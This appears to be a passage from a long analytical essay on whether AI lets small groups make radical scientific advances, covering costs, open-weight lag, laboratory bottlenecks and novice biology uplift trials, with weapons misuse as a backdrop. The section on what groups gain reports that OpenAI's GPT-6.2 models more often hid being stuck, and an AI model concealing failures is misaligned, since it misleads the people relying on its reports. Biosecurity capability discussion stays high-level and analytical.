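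The Russian article *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) describes a more specific objection. In general relativity, the laws of physics don't depend on the choice of coordinates. According to one critic, Chandrasekaran takes this requirement as an axiom without proving that a consistent theory can satisfy it along with his other axioms. Chandrasekaran claims in the paper to show that his version of gravity satisfies the axioms, so the disagreement is about whether he succeeds. Xataka adds that one step in his argument about the number of states in a region rests on reasoning that the paper calls heuristic. The theory also covers only empty space and predicts nothing that anyone can measure today.

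Even if AI derived a theory of quantum gravity flawlessly, physicists would still need evidence that it was correct. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI models, draws a comparison with general relativity. Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. It earned much of its standing later, when observers of the 1919 eclipse confirmed its prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight. Physicists already have several candidate theories of quantum gravity and lack the evidence to choose between them, so an AI that produced another candidate in months would not resolve the question.

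AI has done better in theoretical physics when the question was narrow and people could check the answer. In early 2026, Andrew Strominger of Harvard and three other physicists, one of them at OpenAI, used AI on a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Strominger chose a problem that he could state clearly but that several attempts had failed to solve. ChatGPT-5.2 pro, a public model, proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing them up, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). The gluon result is better evidence of a discovery than the gravity preprint, although it concerns a much smaller question.

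### Discoveries in public archives

In biology, AI can search data that other people have collected. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped find a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The company's researchers had used about 950 agents to search a huge DNA database, which took 21 hours. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that the AI did most of the work by itself, but the company's experts don't know what the system does. CRISPR became important because people learned how to use it, so it is too early to call this find a radical advance.

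The discovery may not have been entirely new either. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the same system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings influenced the search, the agents were partly repeating human work. If they didn't, the agents still reached in a day what specialists had spent years on, but they were not the first to find it. Either way, 21 hours understates what the discovery needed, because it leaves out the years biologists spent collecting and sequencing the DNA.

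Matteo Paz, a high-school student in California, built a machine-learning system in six weeks and used it to find about 1.5 million candidate objects that vary in brightness, such as flickering quasars and pairs of stars that orbit each other. He published the work in *The Astronomical Journal* in 2024. BGR's headline, *This High Schooler Found 1.5 Million Unknown Space Objects That NASA Missed*, makes him sound like a lone discoverer.

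Paz's data came from NEOWISE, a NASA space telescope that had been recording the sky for more than a decade. The archive held nearly 200 billion rows of observations. Paz was in a programme for students at Caltech, where his mentor was Davy Kirkpatrick, a senior astronomer who worked on the same data. Kirkpatrick had originally planned to search a small piece of the sky for variable stars, but Paz's system made it possible to process the whole archive.

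Paz therefore didn't have to pay for the telescope, the decade of observations or the expert who knew what the data could show. His catalogue adds many objects of known kinds, and other astronomers can use it to look for something stranger. A secretive group could also download a public archive, but it would have more trouble finding an expert like Kirkpatrick.

### Where the agents failed

Most of these successes began with a precise question or a clear target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to ordinary research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Repeating one case with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol,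 produced much the same outcome.

There are only two cases, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. People who have answered a question themselves may also judge a different answer harshly. But using unpublished questions was sensible, because the agents could not look up the authors' findings.

The result also marks a change from earlier systems, which often failed at the engineering. In an independent evaluation of the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that writes whole research papers, 42% of the experiments failed because of coding errors, according to IO+. One of its papers still scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop. These results suggest that AI may learn to produce working code and plausible papers well before it can reliably produce research that experts accept. A small group without expert judges could easily mistake such code and papers for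 sound research.

### New concepts or known problems

Riemann and Erdős posed their questions long before any computer could answer them, and some researchers think this points to a lasting limit on AI. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) borrow the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", which is everything within reach of existing knowledge. They think AI is superb at extending and combining ideas in this space, and that perhaps the overwhelming majority of research papers fall within it. In their view, people create new spaces of ideas by changing a field's basic concepts, as Einstein did with space and time. Jeannot says only that AI's ability to produce such shifts remains unproven.

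Jedlička (2026) argues in *Quo Vadis?* that a scientist may now do little more than set the objective, prompt the system and supervise it, and that the main creative contribution need not come from a human. The unit-distance result supports his argument, since the model used tools from a distant field without following an established approach.

In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, but produced an important result that nobody had asked for. It raised a known lower bound in a related question about the zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. The company did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s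 hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. Alpöge announced his proof about three months later, which is a good reason to distrust confident statements about what AI can't do next.

The Riemann proof should be an informative test of the two views. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians value such problems partly because solving them seems to require a new kind of mathematics, or a connection between previously unlinked areas. Alpöge says he supplied the starting point and the substitute for Stepanov's technique, so at least part of the connection came from a person. Claude's contribution is harder to classify because no human yet fully understands the proof. It might contain a new concept that mathematicians will still use in fifty years, or just an enormous number of ordinary steps.

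People also disagree about whether success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI acknowledges that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. These positions are fairly close, since mathematics and coding are the fields where results are easiest to test. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a model that solved quantum gravity and explained its reasoning would count as having human-level general intelligence. Deutsch agreed that it would. This test is hard to apply because physicists first have to agree that the problem has been solved, as the reaction to Chandrasekaran's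 paper shows.

A low-resource group may not need a new concept to make a radical advance. Szilard's chain reaction combined the neutron, which physicists had discovered the year before, with a kind of self-sustaining process that chemists already knew about. The idea was one step from existing knowledge, but it led to a weapon that nobody could have built before. AI could make radical advances even if it only explored ideas that close to what is already known.

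However, someone has to choose a promising place to look, and in the best cases an expert chose it. Alpöge went back to a proof from 1969, and Craig picked one of dozens of proposals for dealing with the weak force. A group without such experts would have to rely on AI for this choice too.

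## What the capability costs and who can get it

A group that relies on AI for expertise first needs a good enough model. It can pay a company for access to one, persuade a company to let it try a model that isn't on general sale, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented computers. For a small project, these routes differ more in how good the model is and how much the group has to reveal about itself than in price.

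### Three ways to get a model

The easiest way to get the capability is to pay for a service. OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. According to Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026), subscribers to several paid ChatGPT plans can use it, and developers can pay $8 per million tokens of input (the text they send to the model) and $40 per million tokens of output (the text it writes). GPT-6.2 Sol, a model for everyday tasks, costs $2 for input and $10 for output. OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Luna, a model for routine work, for $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

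Subscribers need no technical skill, although running many agents at once takes some programming. They need an account and a means of payment, which can usually be traced to a real person or company. The seller also decides which requests the model will refuse, so subscribers get less than the full model in the most dangerous fields. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale of dangerous capabilities. It has tightened its limits on high-risk requests and admits that this may also obstruct legitimate research.

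Companies give some users earlier access or stronger models. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to "a limited set of organizations" and said subscribers would get it over the following days, according to the announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Personal contacts can also help. Strominger got to use OpenAI's in-house model on his gluon problem because a former student, Alex Lupsasca, had joined the company and invited him to visit, according to the Harvard Gazette. This kind of access may be free, but getting it takes a reputation or a useful contact. It is also a poor choice for a group that wants to keep its work secret, because the company knows exactly who is using the model and often why.

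People can use an open-weight model without anyone's approval. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have, and can be retrained on consumer hardware, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI raises prices for GPT-5.6 Sol and gpt-oss-20b on OpenRouter* (2026). But it is a small model, and the strongest open-weight models need servers with several specialised processors and someone who can keep them running. A group can rent the servers, but that again requires an account and payment.

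### The price of a solved problem

Companies that announce a discovery rarely disclose how many failed attempts they paid for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, ran a test that counts failures as well as successes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test, which used 68 of Erdős's conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. An AI agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help or internet access. It had one attempt at each, limited to $300 of computing or 72 hours of work, whichever came first.

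A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. One solution cost $218 and the other $247, and each took less than a day. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all its attempts, the model solved five problems, at a total computing cost of over $220,000.

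The cost per solved problem depends on which attempts are included:

- In the test itself, 68 attempts at $300 come to about $20,000. With two problems solved, that is roughly $10,000 each.
- Across all attempts, $220,000 for five problems is $44,000 each.

The lower figure is slightly artificial. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected this by counting only solutions that cost less than $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 solution to a problem Erdős had worked on since 1931. At the true prices, the run cost about $37,000 and produced three solutions, or about $12,000 each.

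These averages don't show what it costs to solve a particular problem. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 per attempt, and problem 126 in all four, at $154 to $249. But 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems produced no solutions.

A group that needed one particular answer would therefore probably have wasted its money. A group that would have been happy with any answer could have picked 34 of the 68 problems at random and spent $300 on each, about $10,000 in total. It would then have had a 75% chance of picking at least one of the two that the model solved every time. Someone trying to build a weapon is usually closer to needing one particular answer, because most discoveries would be no use to them.

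The averages also leave out Bloom's expertise in choosing the problems. On the other hand, requiring a proof in Lean may have made success more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's solution to the unit-distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. An expert might save money by reading the 18 pages instead, but a group without experts would have to pay for the formal version.

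OpenAI's estimate is much lower. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the company as estimating that the tokens needed to solve the ten problems would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices, or $200 per problem. This covers finding the solutions, but not writing them up or formalising them. The $200 figure is comparable to the $218 and $247 that Epoch's successful attempts cost, not to the averages that include failures.

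These prices are also going out of date quickly. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). People outside OpenAI don't know what it spent, so they can't tell whether the cost per problem fell or the company just bought more attempts.

### The price of 400 million tokens

Chandrasekaran's quantum gravity preprint provides another estimate of cost, whatever its scientific merit. It took 400 million tokens to produce, which an outsider would have had to pay for. The total would depend on how many were output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens.

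| If the 400 million tokens were | GPT-6 Astra, at $10 and $50 per million | GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40 per million |
|---|---|---|
| All input | $4,000 | $3,200 |
| All output | $20,000 | $16,000 |

The actual bill could be lower than any of these figures, because an agent sends much of the same text back to the model at every step, and providers charge less for text they have already processed. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* lists this "cached" input at $0.40 per million tokens. In the coding tasks studied in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input made up 90% to 94% of all tokens, and output only about 3%. With the same split, Chandrasekaran's tokens would cost between $650 and $930 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. Physics research may use a different mix, and it isn't clear whether his total includes cached tokens.

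Even $20,000 is only a fifth of the $100,000 that the working scale allows an individual. Chandrasekaran's own time would probably cost more.

### How fast prices are falling

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper vary widely because researchers measure different things. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But newer models often use far more tokens to answer a question, so the total cost of an answer doesn't always fall when the price per token does.

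In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it costs to run a whole benchmark. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

The smallest estimate of the price decline comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which uses about 21,000 posted prices to build an index of what buyers across the whole market pay for a given level of capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: about 10% to 59%), but it didn't fall in the last six months. Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task.

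That last result is weak evidence that tasks are not getting cheaper. Zhu had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to earlier months, and had counts for only a few of the cheapest models. Zhu therefore says these data can't test Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing a task had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

A research job that costs $10,000 today would cost about $6,000 in a year if its cost fell at Zhu's rate per token, between $1,000 and $2,000 on Gundlach and colleagues' figures, and about $770 on Emberson and Roodman's. A group that wants one job done will look for the cheapest model that can do it, so the larger falls seem more relevant. But the estimates of those larger falls rely on benchmark scores, which are too high if a model saw the questions in training. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks that could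 be checked, and under some methods the price fall was much smaller without those six.

OpenAI's latest prices show how much price per token and cost per task can differ. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI says the new model did better than its predecessor on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Prices can also rise, as they did in November, when the price of using gpt-oss-20b through the online marketplace OpenRouter more than doubled in a day.

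Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that new capabilities don't come only from spending more. It says the length of task AI can complete is growing just as fast when the cost must stay below a fixed fraction of what a person would charge. If capabilities did come only from spending more, low-resource groups would fall steadily further behind.

### How far open-weight models lag

A group that wants to avoid the companies' controls has to use less capable models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

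How far open models lag varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't easily train for. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but describes its data as imperfect.

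Measuring the lag in months can also make the capability gap sound smaller than it is. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model had reached 60, as yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Companies' own staff are further ahead still, because they can use models before release.

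Access to a model that is a few months newer can decide whether a group solves a hard problem at all. In Epoch's first test on the Erdős problems, only the newest model solved any. Epoch didn't test open-weight models, but four strong closed models solved none, so a group relying on open weights would probably have solved none either.

### Why the richest users get there first

Cheaper computing helps everyone, including the groups that are already ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the consequences with a simple model of training costs:

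p = f(i)

Better chips and algorithms make training AI models more cost-efficient every year. This has an access effect, because reaching a given level of performance takes less money. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The greater efficiency also has a performance effect, because the same money buys better performance.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual who all want the same new capability. The large developer gets it first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has it, the large developer has a better one. Dangerous capabilities would usually spread in the same order.

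The same reasoning applies to running a model. If a discovery would take $10 million of inference compute today and an individual can spend $10,000, the price has to fall by a factor of 1,000. This would take three to just over four years at Gundlach and colleagues' rates, but more than thirteen at Zhu's rate per token. If prices fell tenfold a year, after three years a company still spending $10 million could do work that would cost $10 billion today.

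Pilz and colleagues then relax the model's assumptions. Large developers have been increasing their spending and keeping better algorithms to themselves, which widens their lead. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year. Paid services and open weights help narrow that lead by letting small groups use models they could never have trained.

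The leaders' advantage also shrinks once better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one adds very little. If a discovery needs only a certain level of capability, a small group that reaches that level doesn't need the best model. But someone with a better model may already have made the discovery.

### What each kind of group gains

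Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, found that GPT-6 Astra costs about $6 an hour when it writes continuously. In the coding tasks mentioned above, output made up about half the bill, so $12 an hour is a reasonable guess for the total. At that rate, one agent running continuously for a year would cost about $105,000.

| Actor | Example budget | Agents it could run all year |
|---|---|---|
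| Individual | $100,000 | About 1 |
| Team of about ten | $3 million | About 30 |
| Well-funded non-state organisation | $100 million | About 950 |
| Poor state | $500 million | About 4,750 |

Each of these numbers is an upper limit, because it assumes the group spends nothing on staff, premises or equipment. An agent is also not equivalent to a researcher. In November 2026, Epoch gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. OpenAI acknowledges that in two tests its GPT-6.2 models more often hid that they were stuck, for example because a file was missing. A group without experts could lose months to an agent that did this.

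An individual probably gains the most compared with what they had before. Someone who could never have hired a mathematician can now pay a few hundred dollars for an attempt at an open problem. But millions of other people can buy the same service, so an individual gains little advantage over anyone else with the same idea. A team of ten is in a similar position, but it can afford to try many more approaches and has more people to check the results.

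A well-funded organisation can also run the largest open-weight models on its own servers. It then depends less on AI companies, but its models are some months behind the ones those companies sell. A poor state can do this on a larger scale, and its universities can supply experts to choose the problems and judge the answers. The state gains research labour that it could not have trained or hired, but it may still fall further behind the United States and China, whose companies train the leading models and can use them first.

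## Experiments, materials and practical skill

A team of ten that can afford thirty AI agents may still have only one laboratory. The agents could propose a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but if each one takes a week on the team's only suitable instrument, running them all would take almost two years. Adding more agents would not shorten this, though a better agent might if it could tell which ten experiments were worth running.

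Some of the delay is natural, because cells take time to grow and materials take time to wear out. Some comes from scarcity, because instruments are expensive and governments control certain materials. People also need time to learn the practical skills.

### How much faster a project can go

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 how much a computer gains from extra processors when they can share only part of the work. Amdahl's law applies equally to a research project that AI speeds up only in part:

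S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by how long it would take without AI. AI makes that share s times faster, and the whole project becomes S times faster. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before.

| Share of the work AI speeds up (f) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
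| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose a project would take ten years without AI. If nine of those years are reasoning that AI can speed up, the project can become at most ten times faster, because the other year remains. If only five are, even a perfect AI system would just double the speed. In the second case, a system that reasons ten times faster than people already achieves most of the possible gain, so a group without a faster model would lose little time, provided its model can do the work at all.

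AI can also change how much laboratory work a project needs. In the project that is half reasoning, better planning might halve the number of experiments. If the reasoning then took no time, the project would finish four times faster, in two and a half years. But when ideas are easier to generate, researchers also have more to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a drug-discovery model that was used to find toxic molecules instead and listed tens of thousands of candidates within hours.

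Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up a project that a small group would eventually finish without it, but it doesn't determine whether the group can succeed. A group that lacks an essential skill might never finish, so AI that supplied the skill would make the project possible, even if it still took ten years. A group that can't get an essential material will fail no matter how much AI speeds up the rest of the work.

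### Why the best team may get smaller

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to human judgement. In its model, a task consists of many small decisions. AI can handle the routine ones, but a person has to say what is wanted in the novel ones. People also have to divide up the task, check the output and correct mistakes. All of this work grows with the size of the task, so although better AI reduces the effort needed for each unit of work, doubling the size of a task still doubles the human effort.

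Liang supposes that about 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each dependent on understanding the one before. A thousand agents can't find the tenth insight while people are still working on the second. Amdahl's law then limits the speed-up to tenfold. Liang thinks this fits Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. A tenfold speed-up would compress the century into ten years, but five would require 95% of the work to be routine. Nobody has measured the routine share, and it probably differs greatly between fields.

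The model also covers teams. The time a team needs is

T = cE/n + βn + γτn

where n is the number of people, E the size of the task and c the human effort per unit of work. Each extra person adds a cost for coordination, β, and a cost for fitting everyone's output together, γτ, which rises with τ, the rate at which each person and their agents produce work. The first term falls as the team grows and the other two rise. The fastest team therefore has √(cE/(β + γτ)) members.

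With Liang's illustrative numbers, the best team size for a task of 5,000 units is 100 people without AI and 18 with very capable AI. Most of the change comes from c, which falls from 1 to 0.1 because each unit of work needs less human effort. That alone would reduce the best team size to about 32. The rest comes from the assumption that people with agents produce so much that combining their work becomes a burden.

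Under the same formula, a team limited to ten people would take about five times as long as the ideal team of 100 without AI, but only about 19% longer than the ideal team of 18 with it. If Liang's numbers are roughly right, AI removes most of the disadvantage of a small team, at least for desk work.

The model leaves out physical work. Liang acknowledges that laboratory experiments and clinical trials add delays, and expects AI to be "mediocre at pushing the frontier" but very effective at exploiting what people already know. Liang makes an exception for tasks with a precise goal and an answer that a machine can check. The Riemann hypothesis was such a task, so the mathematical results of the following months are weaker evidence against the first half of the forecast than they appear.

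### Choosing the next experiment

AI saves laboratory time only if it chooses experiments well. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested how well AI agents do this, using 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Agents received the records up to each decision and had to commit to the next step. Biologists had verified the tasks, and the grading used 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

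GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and the other three models met between 18% and 30%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The scores may understate the agents' ability, because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that an AI solver passed easily, and because a laboratory's own choice of experiment isn't always the best one. The work comes from Gamow Labs, a company looking for partners in this business.

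When the agents received a one-sentence hint, they turned out to have the knowledge they needed. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint in seconds, but a group of beginners wouldn't know which hint to give. Astra took a median of only five minutes per task, but a badly chosen experiment could set the group back by weeks.

Even interpreting a result can be hard. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a test made of raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. The company says everyday work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, whereas many earlier tests used charts and images chosen for scientific papers. A model could do well on those earlier tests and still misinterpret an unclear photograph of a researcher's own cells.

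### Skill that instructions leave out

Even the most basic job in biology, moving liquid from one container to another, takes tacit knowledge, as the essay *Tacit Knowledge* explains. Instructions written in one laboratory may also need changes in another, because the water, equipment and chemicals differ slightly.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case that tacit knowledge matters for weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which draws on the history of nuclear weapons and interviews with designers. The designers used computer models but needed experience to judge how far to trust them. States that later built a bomb still had to solve many problems themselves, even when they had information from an earlier programme.

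MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. If all design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, a later generation would still have the documents and would know that a bomb was possible. But it would have to partly reinvent the bomb, which would be harder than copying it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence that designing weapons takes practical skill is a serious problem for the idea that a group only needs information. One reply is that equipment can replace skill, as when a machine performs a measurement that once needed a practised eye. Another is that they studied professional designers, who had to produce weapons that armed forces could rely on, while a group that only wanted to cause harm might accept something much cruder. Their evidence also predates AI systems that can analyse a photograph of a failed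 experiment and suggest what went wrong.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They propose splitting it into separate abilities, and suggest that an AI model might give explicit guidance for many of them. They also cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can acquire practical skill, but he was repeating known chemistry. People who tried something similar and failed are also less likely to become case studies, so his success may not be typical.

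Biologists at the non-profit organisation SecureBio make a more precise objection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating all practical skill as equally hard to learn. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they and their co-authors estimate how long each kind takes:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
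| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Some argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. If so, the need for tacit knowledge does little to stop people replicating known work, which is what most discussions of biosecurity are about. A group attempting a radical advance, however, will run into failures that nobody has documented, so it needs skills that take years to learn. No manual or video can show it what success looks like, because nobody has done the work before.

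### The largest trial with novices

By early 2025, AI models did better than specialists on written tests of laboratory problem-solving. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether such models also help beginners with practical laboratory work.

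Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

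The participants received training only in safety and general AI use. They had to work out for themselves which materials to request, and could not message anyone for help. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. At the start these were mainly the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 families, along with GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last weeks.

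The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference of one person is no evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks.

The other results slightly favour AI. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the data, they combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could modestly reduce the chance of success or greatly increase it.

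So few participants succeeded that the trial was too small, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% in a companion survey, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents included 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, so people who knew the field also misjudged how hard the work would be for beginners.

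Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This makes sense for skills people learn by watching. Participants who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, and over the eight weeks the AI group grew less convinced that the models were helping.

The results also support Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Combining several skills was much harder, and only nine of the 153 people across both groups completed the core sequence.

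If ten people each worked alone with the trial's overall success rate of 5.9%, the chance that at least one would finish would be about 45%, and a team could also divide the tasks. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Participants practised the stages separately and never had to join them into a single project. A real group would have to find its own laboratory and materials, do the work without those simplifications, and join the stages together. For a radical advance, it would also have no known procedure to follow.

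### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The trial alone doesn't show why so many people failed. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. They looked at a task that required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them in the laboratory.

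Rodriguez and colleagues found that 29 members of the AI group had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the group's 12 successes give a success rate at the bench of 41%. The original count implied a rate of 21% because it included all 56 members who had asked for the right pieces, many of whom had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

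AI models had often given wrong advice on this task, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models might therefore find more uplift. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so perfect advice on the plan would not have been enough for most of them. The participants who chose correctly may have been more able, in which case fewer than 41% of the others would have succeeded at the bench even with a workable plan.

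Results from computer-based work are much more favourable to AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies, but conclude that AI currently helps far more with digital than with physical work.

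In the other public laboratory trial with novices, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to make bacteria produce a small protein (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Some had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the others had only the internet. The results showed signs of a benefit from AI, but ten people are too few to establish one.

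People with some training may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong. In a test reported in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists planned difficult virology work on paper. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though even the best plans had flaws. An earlier OpenAI study of 100 people, half of them experts, found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4. No published trial appears to have tested whether AI helps experts with hands-on lab work, although a radical advance in biology would most likely come from a group with at least one expert.

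### Buying laboratory work

A group that lacks equipment and practical skill may be able to pay a contract laboratory to run its experiments. Some companies also run "cloud laboratories", where customers direct automated equipment over the internet. AI could make these services easier to use by turning a request in ordinary language into instructions for a machine.

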